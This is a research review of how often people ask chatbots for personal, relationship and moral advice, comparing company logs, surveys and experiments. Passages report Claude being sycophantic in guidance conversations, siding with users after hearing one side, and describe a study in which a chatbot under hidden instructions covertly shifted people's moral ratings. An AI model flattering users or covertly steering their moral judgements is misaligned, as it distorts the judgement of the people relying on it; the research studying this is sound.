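In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers gave a positive result three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. This difference in ordinary use is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, rather than because speaking makes people open up. When the researchers ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by voice and some by text, the text users showed more emotional signs per message. Either way, a study of only typed conversations will tend to miss some of the most personal ones.

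Anthropic published its study of typed conversations with Claude in June 2025. The researchers started with 4,459,238 conversations from two weeks in April and removed those mainly meant to produce content, such as cover letters, blog posts and short stories. From the rest, they kept conversations in which someone used Claude for interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. This left 131,484, or 2.9% of the original sample. Most were about interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

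Anthropic said this matched the low rates OpenAI and MIT had found. The agreement is loose because Phang and colleagues published no overall share, but both teams found that emotional conversations are a small part of chatbot use.

To check whether their categories missed much, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to identify the conversations that mattered emotionally to the user in a separate sample of 116,015. Of the conversations it identified, 86% fell into at least one of the study's categories. The other 14% were often requests for medical information, dream interpretations, or analyses of poems, which the researchers had deliberately left out. Someone frightened by a test result who asks what it means would be in this group, so the 2.9% figure excludes some people in distress. It also excludes nearly everyone with a calm question about a mortgage.

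### Conversations with a decision in them

Anthropic's April 2026 study came much closer to measuring guidance-seeking. It counted conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives, typically with questions that start "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" After filtering for unique users, about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 remained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 37,657 of them as requests for guidance.

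Anthropic's figure of roughly 6% is a share of 639,000 conversations (37,657 ÷ 639,000 = 5.9%). Its summary describes the figure as 6% of a random sample of one million, so a reader could wrongly calculate 60,000 conversations.

The researchers then sorted the guidance conversations into nine domains: health and wellness, careers, relationships, finance, law, parenting, personal development, ethics, and spirituality. These domains covered 98% of the guidance conversations, and the four largest made up 76%. The last column of the table gives each domain's share of all 639,000 conversations.

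| Domain | Share of guidance conversations | Number, roughly | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 27% | 10,200 | 1.6% |
| Professional and career | 26% | 9,800 | 1.5% |
| Relationships | 12% | 4,500 | 0.7% |
| Personal finance | 11% | 4,100 | 0.6% |
| Everything else | 24% | 9,000 | 1.4% |

Only about one in eight guidance conversations on Claude was mainly about a relationship, although newspaper stories about people asking chatbots for advice tend to be about love. Health and careers each had more than twice as many conversations as relationships. The relationships domain might be larger if a conversation could count towards more than one domain. For example, a quarrel with a boss that might end in resignation could easily count as career guidance.

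The main weakness of the 6% figure is that it covers only Claude's users. According to Anthropic's 2025 study, the vast majority of Claude use was for work, but only about a third of ChatGPT messages were work-related in Rijo's figures for September 2026. People therefore probably ask ChatGPT for personal guidance more often, as the leaked document suggests.

### The leaked 15%

*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people ask for life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and that nearly half of those conversations are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. The numbers come from an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave to *The New York Times*, which published "A.I. Is His Wingman", by Kashmir Hill, on 29 November 2026. OpenAI had not published the 15% figure. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa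 il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same two numbers.

Neither account explains how OpenAI got the 15%, including what it counted as life advice, which months or countries the sample covered, whether the sample included teenagers, or whether one message asking for advice was enough for a conversation to count. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a number it was keeping to itself, which makes the figure more credible than most of the commissioned polls. But an internal team can use a rough definition that it would not put in a paper.

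Set beside the others, the leaked figure is the highest by a long way.

| Count | What the classifier looked for | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Conversations with an emotional or psychological motive | Claude conversations | 2.9% |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, September 2025 | Relationships, feelings and personal reflection | ChatGPT messages, one per conversation | 1.9% |
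| Anthropic, April 2026 | What someone should do in their own life | Claude conversations, unique users | 5.9% |
| OpenAI internal document, November 2026 | Life advice, with no published definition | ChatGPT conversations | About 15% |

The interpersonal part of the leaked figure is the hardest to explain. Nearly half of 15% is about 7% of conversations, but the 2025 paper put only 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection, a category that should cover most of the same topics. Use may have grown in the more than a year between the two counts, though some of the gap could come from how each count treats conversations that mix topics.

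Kyle, the man in Hill's article, uses ChatGPT and Claude to polish his profile on the dating app Hinge, interpret messages from his dates and draft appeals after Hinge banned him. Under OpenAI's published labels, only the request to interpret a message clearly belongs to relationships. The profile would probably count as editing and the appeals as personal writing, but someone judging the whole conversation could fairly call it all life advice.

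The two OpenAI figures don't contradict each other, even assuming no growth. If 7% of conversations include interpersonal advice, and 27% of the messages in those conversations carry the relationships label, then drawing one message from each conversation gives 1.9% (0.07 × 0.27 = 0.019). The 27% is a guess chosen to fit, but it is plausible.

The gap between ChatGPT's 15% and Claude's 6% might exist mostly because a larger share of Claude use is for work. About 68% of ChatGPT messages are not for work. If the same is roughly true of conversations, 15% of all ChatGPT conversations is about 22% of the personal ones. If a third of Claude conversations were personal, Anthropic's 5.9% would be about 18% of those. Anthropic hasn't published the actual share of personal conversations, which is needed to check this explanation.

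Work use can't explain why the mix of topics is so different. Relationships were 12% of guidance conversations on Claude, while interpersonal problems were nearly half of life advice on ChatGPT. As a share of all conversations, the difference is roughly tenfold (0.7% against 7%). "Interpersonal" is a broader category than "relationships" because it can include colleagues and neighbours, and Anthropic assigns each conversation to only one domain, which moves some of these problems into careers or parenting. OpenAI's "life advice" may also have left out most questions about health and money, which would make the interpersonal share look large. People may in fact ask ChatGPT more about relationships and Claude more about careers, but nobody has classified both companies' conversations with the same definitions.

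Anthropic's 6% is the most reliable figure for guidance-seeking, because the company published its definition and that definition fits the one used here. The share on ChatGPT is probably higher, and 15% is plausible if life advice includes health, work and money as well as relationships.

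## Why do surveys and chat records give such different pictures?

Surveys suggest that at least one American adult in ten asks chatbots for personal advice, but in the first large count of ChatGPT messages, 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. Both can be right, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of messages. The best-known argument over these numbers began with forum posts rather than surveys or chat logs.

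### Forum posts against logs

Chatterji and colleagues contrasted the 1.9% in their ChatGPT study with a *Harvard Business Review* ranking compiled by the consultant Marc Zao-Sanders. Mishra (2025) notes in *Artificial Intimacy* that therapy and companionship rose from second place in that ranking in 2024 to first in 2025. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the ChatGPT study, replied that nothing like this appeared in the logs.

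Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, argued that his results and those of OpenAI's researchers hardly disagree. Therapy and companionship ranked first in his data with only about 4% of cases. That was enough because he used well over 100 categories, averaging less than 1% each. OpenAI's researchers used 24 categories, averaging about 4% each, so their 1.9% looks small.

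That answer supports the number but not the ranking, which depends on how finely the list is divided. By his own account, 20% of his cases were about learning and education, so a single education category would have ranked well above therapy.

Forum posts also overrepresent experiences that people want to tell others about. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, found that 20% of posts about therapy were personal stories of a good outcome, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Belshaw writes in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that the ranking came without a methodology, so nobody can work out how large this effect was.

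Six Pixels' *The Most Human Thing About Artificial Intelligence* reports that therapy and companionship ranked first again in 2026. That year's ranking drew on nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, according to Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*. A larger sample doesn't help much if people still post the same sort of experience.

Zao-Sanders points out that people writing on forums under an alias will describe things they would hide elsewhere, and that they sometimes come back to say how it turned out. Forum posts are a good way to discover that a kind of use exists and how it can affect someone, but a bad way to measure how common it is.

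Deming was therefore right about the ranking, but the 1.9% figure doesn't measure how many people ask for personal advice. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* invites that misreading by giving the figure under a question about using ChatGPT for personal advice.

### How a small share can go with a wide reach

According to the United Nations University, ChatGPT received over 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, or about 18 billion a week. If 1.9% were on these topics, that is roughly 340 million a week. OpenAI put weekly users at 700 million, so the average user sent about 26 messages a week, and about one every two weeks on these topics.

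Nobody sends half a message, so the question is how unevenly people send them. A simple formula converts one measure into the other:

reach = message share × messages per user ÷ messages on the topic per person who asks

Twenty-six messages a week is about 110 a month. If every user sent two messages a month about a relationship, a question and one follow-up, those would make up 1.8% of all messages (2 ÷ 110). Reach would be 100%, but the share would still be close to the 1.9% found in the log. The table keeps the share at 1.9% and varies how many messages each person who asks sends on the topic.

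| Messages about relationships per month, for each person who asks | Share of users who ask in a month |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 40 | 5% |
| 100 | 2% |

The 21% estimate is close to Pew's finding that 20% of American chatbot users turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. The match doesn't confirm either number, since 10 messages is only a guess and Pew asked about a wider range of things over no fixed period. But a log share of 1.9% doesn't show that the survey is wrong.

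The calculation is rough because it treats weekly users as the same people all month and assumes that conversations about relationships are of average length. If those conversations run longer, the true number of messages is above 340 million.

A US panel shows the same pattern in real conversations. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses ChatGPT conversations that volunteers shared from July 2025 to June 2026, and its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of conversations, but 47% of the people had at least one such conversation. Those who had any averaged about nine in the year. More than half of these conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, so they are closer to personal guidance than the label suggests.

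Many people who ask chatbots for advice do so rarely. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 51 of the 106 participants who had ever asked a chatbot about a personal decision did so a few times a month or less.

Heavy users widen the gap between surveys and chat records. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The average was 162 conversations per person but the median was 60, so the less active half supplied at most 19% of the total. If one of them asked a single question about a divorce, it would barely change the overall share of conversations about personal decisions, though it might be the most important thing that person ever asked a chatbot.

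### One topic in three logs

The difference between counting people and counting messages can't explain why chat logs differ from one another. Relationships account for about 0.7% of Claude conversations in Anthropic's 2026 study, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in 2024–25, and about 7% of ChatGPT conversations in the leaked document that Faisal describes.

Relationships make up 0.7% of Claude conversations and 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and much of that gap probably comes from who uses the two products. If a third of Claude conversations are personal, relationships make up about 2.1% of the personal ones. If 68% of ChatGPT messages are personal, as in September 2026, the equivalent figure is 2.8%. The remaining gap is small enough that different definitions could explain it, because OpenAI's label also covers people who aren't asking for anything.

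The user base affects the results even when the classifier stays the same. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used one classifier to identify personal questions with no factual answer in two collections of real chats. It flagged 38% of prompts in ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection, and 18% in WildChat, an older one, even though the researchers had already removed WildChat's purely factual and creative requests.

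Growth, the unit of counting or the unpublished definition could each explain most of the gap between 1.9% and 7%. To tell which does, OpenAI would have to apply its published label to whole conversations from both years, and it has not released such a count.

The definition of a health conversation can change the estimate even within one set of chat records. In Rutgers University's panel, health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. In the same year, the share was 22% when a classifier counted every conversation that included any health question, with emotional support treated as a health topic. Emotional support made up a fifth of that larger group, or about 4.4% of all conversations, which is more than twice the 1.9% that OpenAI's researchers found for a similar label.

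### What a classifier's mistakes do to a rare topic

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and each has its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of genuine cases that the classifier catches. Specificity is the share of everything else that it correctly leaves out. Together they determine the published figure:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

If 2% of messages are truly about a topic, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity gives a published share of 3.8% (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02), almost double the true share. More than half of the messages it counts are off-topic. For a rare topic, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because there are so many more off-topic messages to mislabel.

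The formula can also be used to estimate the true share from a published figure. The classifier behind the 1.9% can't have wrongly counted more than 1.9% of the messages that didn't mention a relationship, or it would have produced a higher figure even if nobody had mentioned one. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be about 1%. With no false positives and a sensitivity of 70%, the true share would be 2.7%. The published figure could be off by almost half in either direction without anybody noticing.

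Mistakes alone could turn 1.9% into the 7% in the leaked document only if the second classifier wrongly flagged more than 5% of all other conversations. That would be a poor classifier, though an internal team working quickly might build one.

Classifiers are difficult to check thoroughly. Cheng and colleagues had a person read 100 prompts that their classifier had marked irrelevant, and the person agreed about 98 of them. That is a good result in a collection where personal questions are common. But if a classifier finds a topic in 2% of messages, and 2% of the remaining messages are also about that topic, it has found only about half of the real cases. A sample of 100 is also far too small to distinguish a miss rate of 2% from one of 0.5%.

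Cheng and colleagues also note that WildChat, on which OpenAI's researchers tested their classifier, contains too many power users to be representative. The classifier may be more or less accurate on messages from occasional users, such as someone who asks ChatGPT about her mother twice a week.

### What people leave out when a pollster asks

The same formula describes a survey if sensitivity is the share of people who ask chatbots for advice who say so, and specificity is the share of everyone else who say no. If 20% of adults ask for personal advice, 60% of them admit it, and 3% of the others carelessly say yes, the poll would report about 14%. These rates are invented, but they show how a survey can underestimate use even when some careless answers raise the total.

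Some people who have used a chatbot for a personal or moral decision say in surveys that they haven't, because they are embarrassed or have forgotten. Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that the stigma around AI use discourages people from sharing their conversations. People forget easily because asking a chatbot something takes seconds. Phang and colleagues warn more generally that users' answers may reflect how they see themselves more than what they do.

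Some people use a chatbot for a personal decision without thinking of it as asking for advice. A man who types "Write a text telling her I can't make it" has let a chatbot decide what to say to his girlfriend, but he could truthfully tell a pollster that he has never asked one for advice about her. OpenAI would label his message as personal writing, so neither the survey nor the chat records would count him as seeking advice.

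Some people in volunteer panels tend to answer yes regardless of the question, which raises survey figures. Some polls also use statements so broad that they count people who only wanted a fact. A survey figure for personal advice can therefore be too high or too low, and the error depends heavily on the panel and the wording.

### What the companies' logs leave out

Chat logs don't rely on people's memory, but they leave out some users, which skews the figures in both directions. Excluding business accounts makes personal topics look more common than they are across all of ChatGPT, while these topics probably look less common because people who refuse to share their data are also left out. Zao-Sanders notes that logs also miss people who use a chatbot without logging in, some of whom may want no record of their question.

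The omission of minors may matter most. Gizmodo points out that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the 2025 study, which excluded everyone younger. It compares this with a Common Sense Media survey in which about one in three teenagers used AI chatbots for social interaction and relationships. The survey figure is a share of people rather than messages, so it doesn't contradict the 1.9%, but it describes a group missing from the study's chat records.

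If a woman asks ChatGPT for recipes but takes her marriage to a companion app, OpenAI's records show a person interested only in food.

### Comparing the same people's answers and chats

Comparing people's survey answers with their own chats is the best way to find out how wrong the answers are. Cheng and colleagues did this with 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Each person ranked the ways they had used AI, then uploaded their chat history to a tool that classified it. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

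The classifier distinguished eight ways of using a chatbot for personal questions. In four of them the user wants the chatbot to provide a verdict, an interpretation, a decision or a finished text, and in the other four the user wants help producing their own. For example, a user who asks whether their manager was unfair falls in the first group, and one who asks what would make a criticism fair or unfair falls in the second.

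Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent use. Asking the chatbot to make a decision was the most common use in the logs but ranked third in people's own accounts. Asking it to lay out the considerations on a moral or social judgement ranked second in their accounts but second to last in the logs. In 49% of cases where one of the four verdict-seeking uses was among a person's actual top three, that person had left it out or ranked it near the bottom. The figure for the other uses was 19%.

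After seeing the results, one participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Nearly all participants accepted the analysis as accurate, but some of the mismatch could still come from participants interpreting the eight descriptions differently from how the classifier applied them.

The finding suggests that polls about how, or how often, people use chatbots will understate how much they ask to be told what to do. It is weaker evidence of how many people do this. The researchers chose people who already reported personal use, so the study can't show how many of those who ask would deny it to a pollster. The sample was also small and unusual. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished.

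Researchers could fill that gap by taking a large panel of people who share their chat histories, such as the one at Rutgers, asking them Pew's question, and checking their answers against their chats. This would directly measure the survey's sensitivity and specificity among people willing to share.

People who share their chat histories may differ from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that established ChatGPT users who donated their histories had a median of 0.252 conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for those who did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares only how much people use ChatGPT, not what they use it for. Someone who has spent a month asking how to hide a debt from her husband may use it no more than anyone else, but be much less willing to share her history.

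## How often do people bring moral questions to chatbots, and do the answers move them?

Few surveys ask about moral advice directly. The uses that Pew Research Center listed in February 2026 ranged from information searches to companionship but did not include moral questions. Evidence on how many people ask such questions comes mostly from polls about religion and a small part of Anthropic's logs. The evidence on influence is better. In several experiments, a chatbot's advice changed people's moral judgements, usually modestly, but how long the change lasts is less clear.

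### What surveys of faith can tell

In the Elon University poll, 26% of AI companion users, or at least 7% of adult internet users, had explored spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. That group includes anyone who only wanted to know what the Stoics taught.

Barna, an American firm that polls on religion, got a much higher figure from a narrower group. Its *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* reports that about a third of practising Christians had used AI for spiritual guidance or Bible-related questions in the past month. These still ranked near the bottom of the uses listed, well below looking things up and getting advice on a decision. "Bible-related questions" would also cover simple factual questions about the Bible. Barna surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025, using quotas rather than random selection, and worked with Gloo, a technology company that serves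 churches.

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 Americans, in March and September 2025, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more". All of them came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers wanted to know who asks more often, so their paper gives correlations and not the share of people who ask.

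As the researchers expected, religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation between religious practice (how often people prayed and attended services) and how often they asked was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. Religious practice therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. Religious people also sought moral advice more often from other sources, such as people they knew. On its own, this general habit of seeking advice statistically explained 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second.

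The explanation is plausible. However, Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, but not for overall chatbot use. In Barna's survey, 44% of practising Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults, so some of the correlation may reflect heavier AI use in general. People who tend to pick high numbers on any scale would also strengthen the correlation, since the same respondents rated their prayer, advice-seeking and chatbot use in one sitting.

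### Why so few conversations count as ethics

In Anthropic's 2026 study of guidance-seeking, ethics and spirituality were two of the five smallest domains, which together made up about 22% of guidance conversations. If the five were equal in size, ethics would make up about 4% of guidance conversations, or roughly one in 400 of all Claude conversations. Ethics can't be larger than personal finance, the smallest of the top four domains, so it makes up at most 11% of guidance conversations, or about 0.65% of all conversations.

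These numbers are small because people rarely say that a question is moral. For example, a man might write: "Mum has fallen twice this month. My sister sends money but never visits. I promised Dad I'd never put her in a home, but my wife is exhausted and I've used up my leave. What should I do?"

He has asked at least three moral questions: whether a promise to his late father still binds him, whether his sister is doing her share, and how much he can ask of his wife for his mother's sake. But the message doesn't read like a question about ethics, and most of the conversation will probably be about falls, carers and costs. Anthropic's classifier would probably put it under health or relationships. If Zheng and colleagues asked him how often he seeks moral advice from a chatbot, he might well say never, because he thinks he was asking about his mother.

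The reply will still have moral content. For example, a chatbot that answers "You've done enough, and a good home isn't abandonment" has taken a position on the promise.

Nobody has counted the guidance conversations that contain a moral question but are mainly about something else. If the ethics domain is 4% of guidance conversations, and if half of the relationship conversations and a tenth of the others also contain a moral question (both shares are guesses), then about 18% of guidance conversations contain one (4 + 6 + 8). That would be 1.1% of all Claude conversations, more than four times the share of the ethics domain alone.

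A company could replace the guesses by asking its classifier a second question about every guidance conversation, such as whether the answer depends on what the user owes someone else. The question would need careful wording and the "nothing notable" option that Anthropic recommends, so that Claude doesn't find a moral question in every conversation. Testing the wording on public chats isn't enough, because Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

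How a moral question is categorized also affects what is known about the quality of the answer. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality, the highest rate of any domain, compared with 9% overall. In relationship conversations, where the rate was also high, a common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. A count of ethics conversations would miss these moral verdicts. The sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

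### How people describe it

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions in communities about AI, mental health and religion. Posters said they talk to chatbots about life because a chatbot is always available, doesn't know who they are, doesn't judge them and isn't burdened by listening. Each reason applies especially strongly to moral questions. A person who has done something shameful may find it easier to describe it to a program than to a priest or a sister.

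The researchers sorted the uses by the psychological need they serve. They placed moral, existential and spiritual reflection under autonomy, the need to act on values a person recognises as their own. The risks they list include chatbots replacing existing moral or spiritual authorities, and validation turning into encouragement of a delusion. Some replies from other posters endorse a person's use of a chatbot, while others challenge it. Huang and colleagues also review scholars who object that a chatbot can carry moral or theological assumptions into its answers without being accountable for them or having lived through anything.

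Huang and colleagues don't try to generalise from these posts. People may also describe their own use more favourably than is accurate. Cheng and colleagues' volunteers, for example, overestimated how often they asked a chatbot to lay out moral considerations rather than decide for them.

### Less trusted than people, but about as persuasive

Americans have been sceptical of AI as a moral adviser. In a 2024 American Bible Society survey, 58% didn't think AI would "aid in moral reasoning", according to Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024). Barna's November 2025 survey asked a different question and found more openness. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of American adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed, while 83% worried about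 AI misinterpreting scripture.

Experiments find the same reluctance. A 2025 study by University of Kent psychologists found that people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones even when both gave identical advice, according to Medical Economics. The university's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people were most wary of utilitarian advice, which favours the best total outcome.

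An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, but its participants rated the answers before they knew that AI had written some of them. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reports that they often preferred AI's answers to moral dilemmas and found them more virtuous and trustworthy. People can think well of moral advice and still rate it lower once they learn that it came from AI.

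People can be influenced by a chatbot's moral advice even when they trust it less than a human's. In one of three experiments in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by language models on everyday moral dilemmas. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules. A poll that asks people whether they trust AI on moral matters is therefore a poor guide to whether its answers influence them.

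Landes and colleagues mainly wanted to know why people changed their minds. Being convinced by a chatbot's reasons may improve someone's understanding of the problem, which simply deferring to it does not. In another of the experiments, a chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones may have made people less likely to follow the advice. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if it does.

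That may be a little harsh, because people can often supply the reasons themselves in an everyday dilemma, so a bare "apologise to her" might remind them of something they already believed. The finding is still evidence against the hope that chatbots mainly help people think, because if they did, better reasons should have had more effect.

### Five minutes with a chatbot that wants to change your mind

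*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about influence. It reports a laboratory study of 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short incidents, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the incident again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight once more.

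In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the incident under hidden instructions to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5 and raise it if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

| What the chatbot did | People | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
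| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter group moved by about a point and a quarter and the lenient group by half a point. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that nobody noticed the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, because people can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and like it just as much.

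Teng and colleagues report very large effects, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.8 is conventionally large. For the stricter group they report 1.58 straight after the chat and 2.27 two weeks later, although the second figure is 2.07 in their abstract. Dividing the same differences by the pooled standard deviation, which is the usual method, gives about 0.95 both times. For the lenient group it gives 0.58 and 0.69 instead of the published 0.83 and 1.05. These effects are still sizeable for a five-minute chat. They also write in the abstract that the effect grew over the two weeks, but neither group's ratings changed significantly between those two measurements.

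The most serious objection is regression to the mean. Somebody who gives the manager an 8 on a bad day will probably give a lower number next time, whatever happens in between, and somebody who gives a 2 will probably give a higher one. The chatbot always pushed in the direction the ratings were likely to drift anyway. The average for the neutral rounds can't rule this out, because it mixes ratings that started high with ratings that started low, and their drifts cancel out.

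The researchers anticipated this and split the neutral rounds by starting point. Straight after the chat, ratings had moved only where the chatbot had argued for a change, so the immediate effect holds, though it is only narrowly significant in the lenient direction (p = 0.045). Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral rounds fell without any persuasion, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. This narrowed the gap between the two sets of ratings, and Teng and colleagues don't report how much of it remained, though they read the pattern as proof that the persuasion lasted. The evidence for an immediate change is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a lasting one.

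The neutral chats differed from the others in topic as well as in persuasion, so five minutes of discussing the manager with a friend, or with a chatbot not set up to persuade, might also have moved the ratings. The researchers suggest that AI may persuade more durably than people do, since an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days, but their study did not include a human persuader for comparison.

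The change was also narrower than the term "moral values" suggests. Participants revised their immorality ratings for a few mild incidents involving strangers. The chatbot had a small effect at first on how severely they thought the wrongdoers should be punished, and no overall effect after two weeks. The researchers' explanation is that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, and that people decide on punishment by a partly separate process.

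Ordinary chatbots have no hidden instruction to argue against the user's view. If they are sycophantic, they reinforce it, so a man who is already sure his sister is selfish becomes surer. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change people's moral judgements, but it doesn't show in which direction everyday conversations change them.

### Which adviser people choose

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* describes an experiment on a different question, what sort of moral adviser people want. The researchers recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, who filled in a standard questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots answered each dilemma.

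The researchers tailored the answers to each person. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, and who is torn between a promotion and time with the children, one chatbot would recommend family time because being there is how one cares for them. A second would also recommend family time, but because turning down this promotion leaves them free for a bigger offer later, which matters less to this person. The third would appeal to caring but recommend the promotion, because the extra money is how they will care for the children in the long run.

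Participants most often wanted to ask the third chatbot, choosing it 40% of the time, compared with about 30% for the one that shared only their decision and 32% for the one that shared both. Picking at random would have given each about 33%, so the preference is real but moderate. People may like an adviser who starts from what they care about and then shows them something they hadn't considered.

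The preference weakened when the researchers described new tasks and asked which chatbot, if any, participants would use. Choices shifted by 12.9 points towards the chatbot that shared both its decision and its reasons, compared with the one that shared only its reasons. Participants also rejected all three chatbots more often as the chatbot's role grew, from 12% of choices when they would only consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

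Of these same 121 people, 45% said they ask a chatbot for advice on a personal decision at least a few times a week. Most were frequent chatbot users, and all do paid tasks online, so this is weak evidence about the public. A representative sample matters less for the experiment, because it compares each person's choices with their own other choices. Even so, people who rarely use chatbots might want something different from an adviser.

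A more serious objection is that the researchers inferred each participant's own decision from the values questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Someone who ranks caring above achievement may still want the promotion, and for that person the chatbot recommending "the opposite decision" was the one that agreed with them. Some of the 40% may therefore have chosen a chatbot that agreed with them. The researchers had 42 people check that the answers conveyed the intended recommendations and values, but that shows only that the answers were clear. Asking participants for their own decision on each dilemma before showing them the three replies would settle whether they were choosing agreement.

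## Who asks, and who does not?

The use of chatbots for personal advice varies more with age than with sex, race, schooling or income. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 20% of American adults under 30 said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 10% of all adults and 2% of those aged 65 and over. The surveys don't always agree on the direction of the other gaps.

### Age

Older people use chatbots less for everything, so their low figure for emotional support could simply mean that few of them use chatbots. To correct for this, the table divides the share of each age group that uses chatbots for each purpose by the share that uses them at all. The shares for each purpose come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and the shares of chatbot users come from Gottfried and colleagues.

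| Age | Ever use a chatbot | Use one for emotional support or advice | Use one for medical advice | Support or advice, share of chatbot users | Medical advice, share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 20% | 27% | 30% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 13% | 25% | 21% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 4% | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 2% | 11% | 9% | 48% |

Among people who use chatbots, a pensioner is at least as likely as a 25-year-old to ask about a medical problem. The age gap in medical advice therefore comes entirely from how many people use chatbots. For emotional support, users under 30 are still about three times as likely to ask as users over 50. That difference and the roughly threefold difference in chatbot use multiply to give the tenfold gap between the youngest and oldest adults. (The 2% is a rounded number, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to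 14.)

Older users may have a spouse to talk to, or fewer breakups and job offers to discuss. They may also be less willing to call a conversation "emotional support", even when it was about a quarrel with a daughter.

Elon University found a different age pattern, with no fall in AI companion use between people's twenties and their forties. Companion users made up 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29, 38% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those aged 65 and over. But most of them had used AI for amusement, and the shares in Pew's survey who use chatbots for fun or entertainment were 33%, 36%, 20% and 7% in the same age groups, very similar to Elon's up to age 64. Elon's pattern probably describes who uses chatbots for fun better than who asks them for advice.

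Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a much higher figure. In a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, 53.6% said they use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That is hard to believe as a share of all adults, because only 49% told Pew two months later that they use chatbots for anything. The George Mason survey also found use highest among younger people, though, at 80% of those aged 25 to 34.

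### Age or generation?

A 24-year-old woman may ask ChatGPT about her boyfriend because people her age have a lot of questions about relationships, or because her generation had chatbots at university. If the reason is her age, she will ask less as she gets older, but if it is her generation, she will still be asking at 60.

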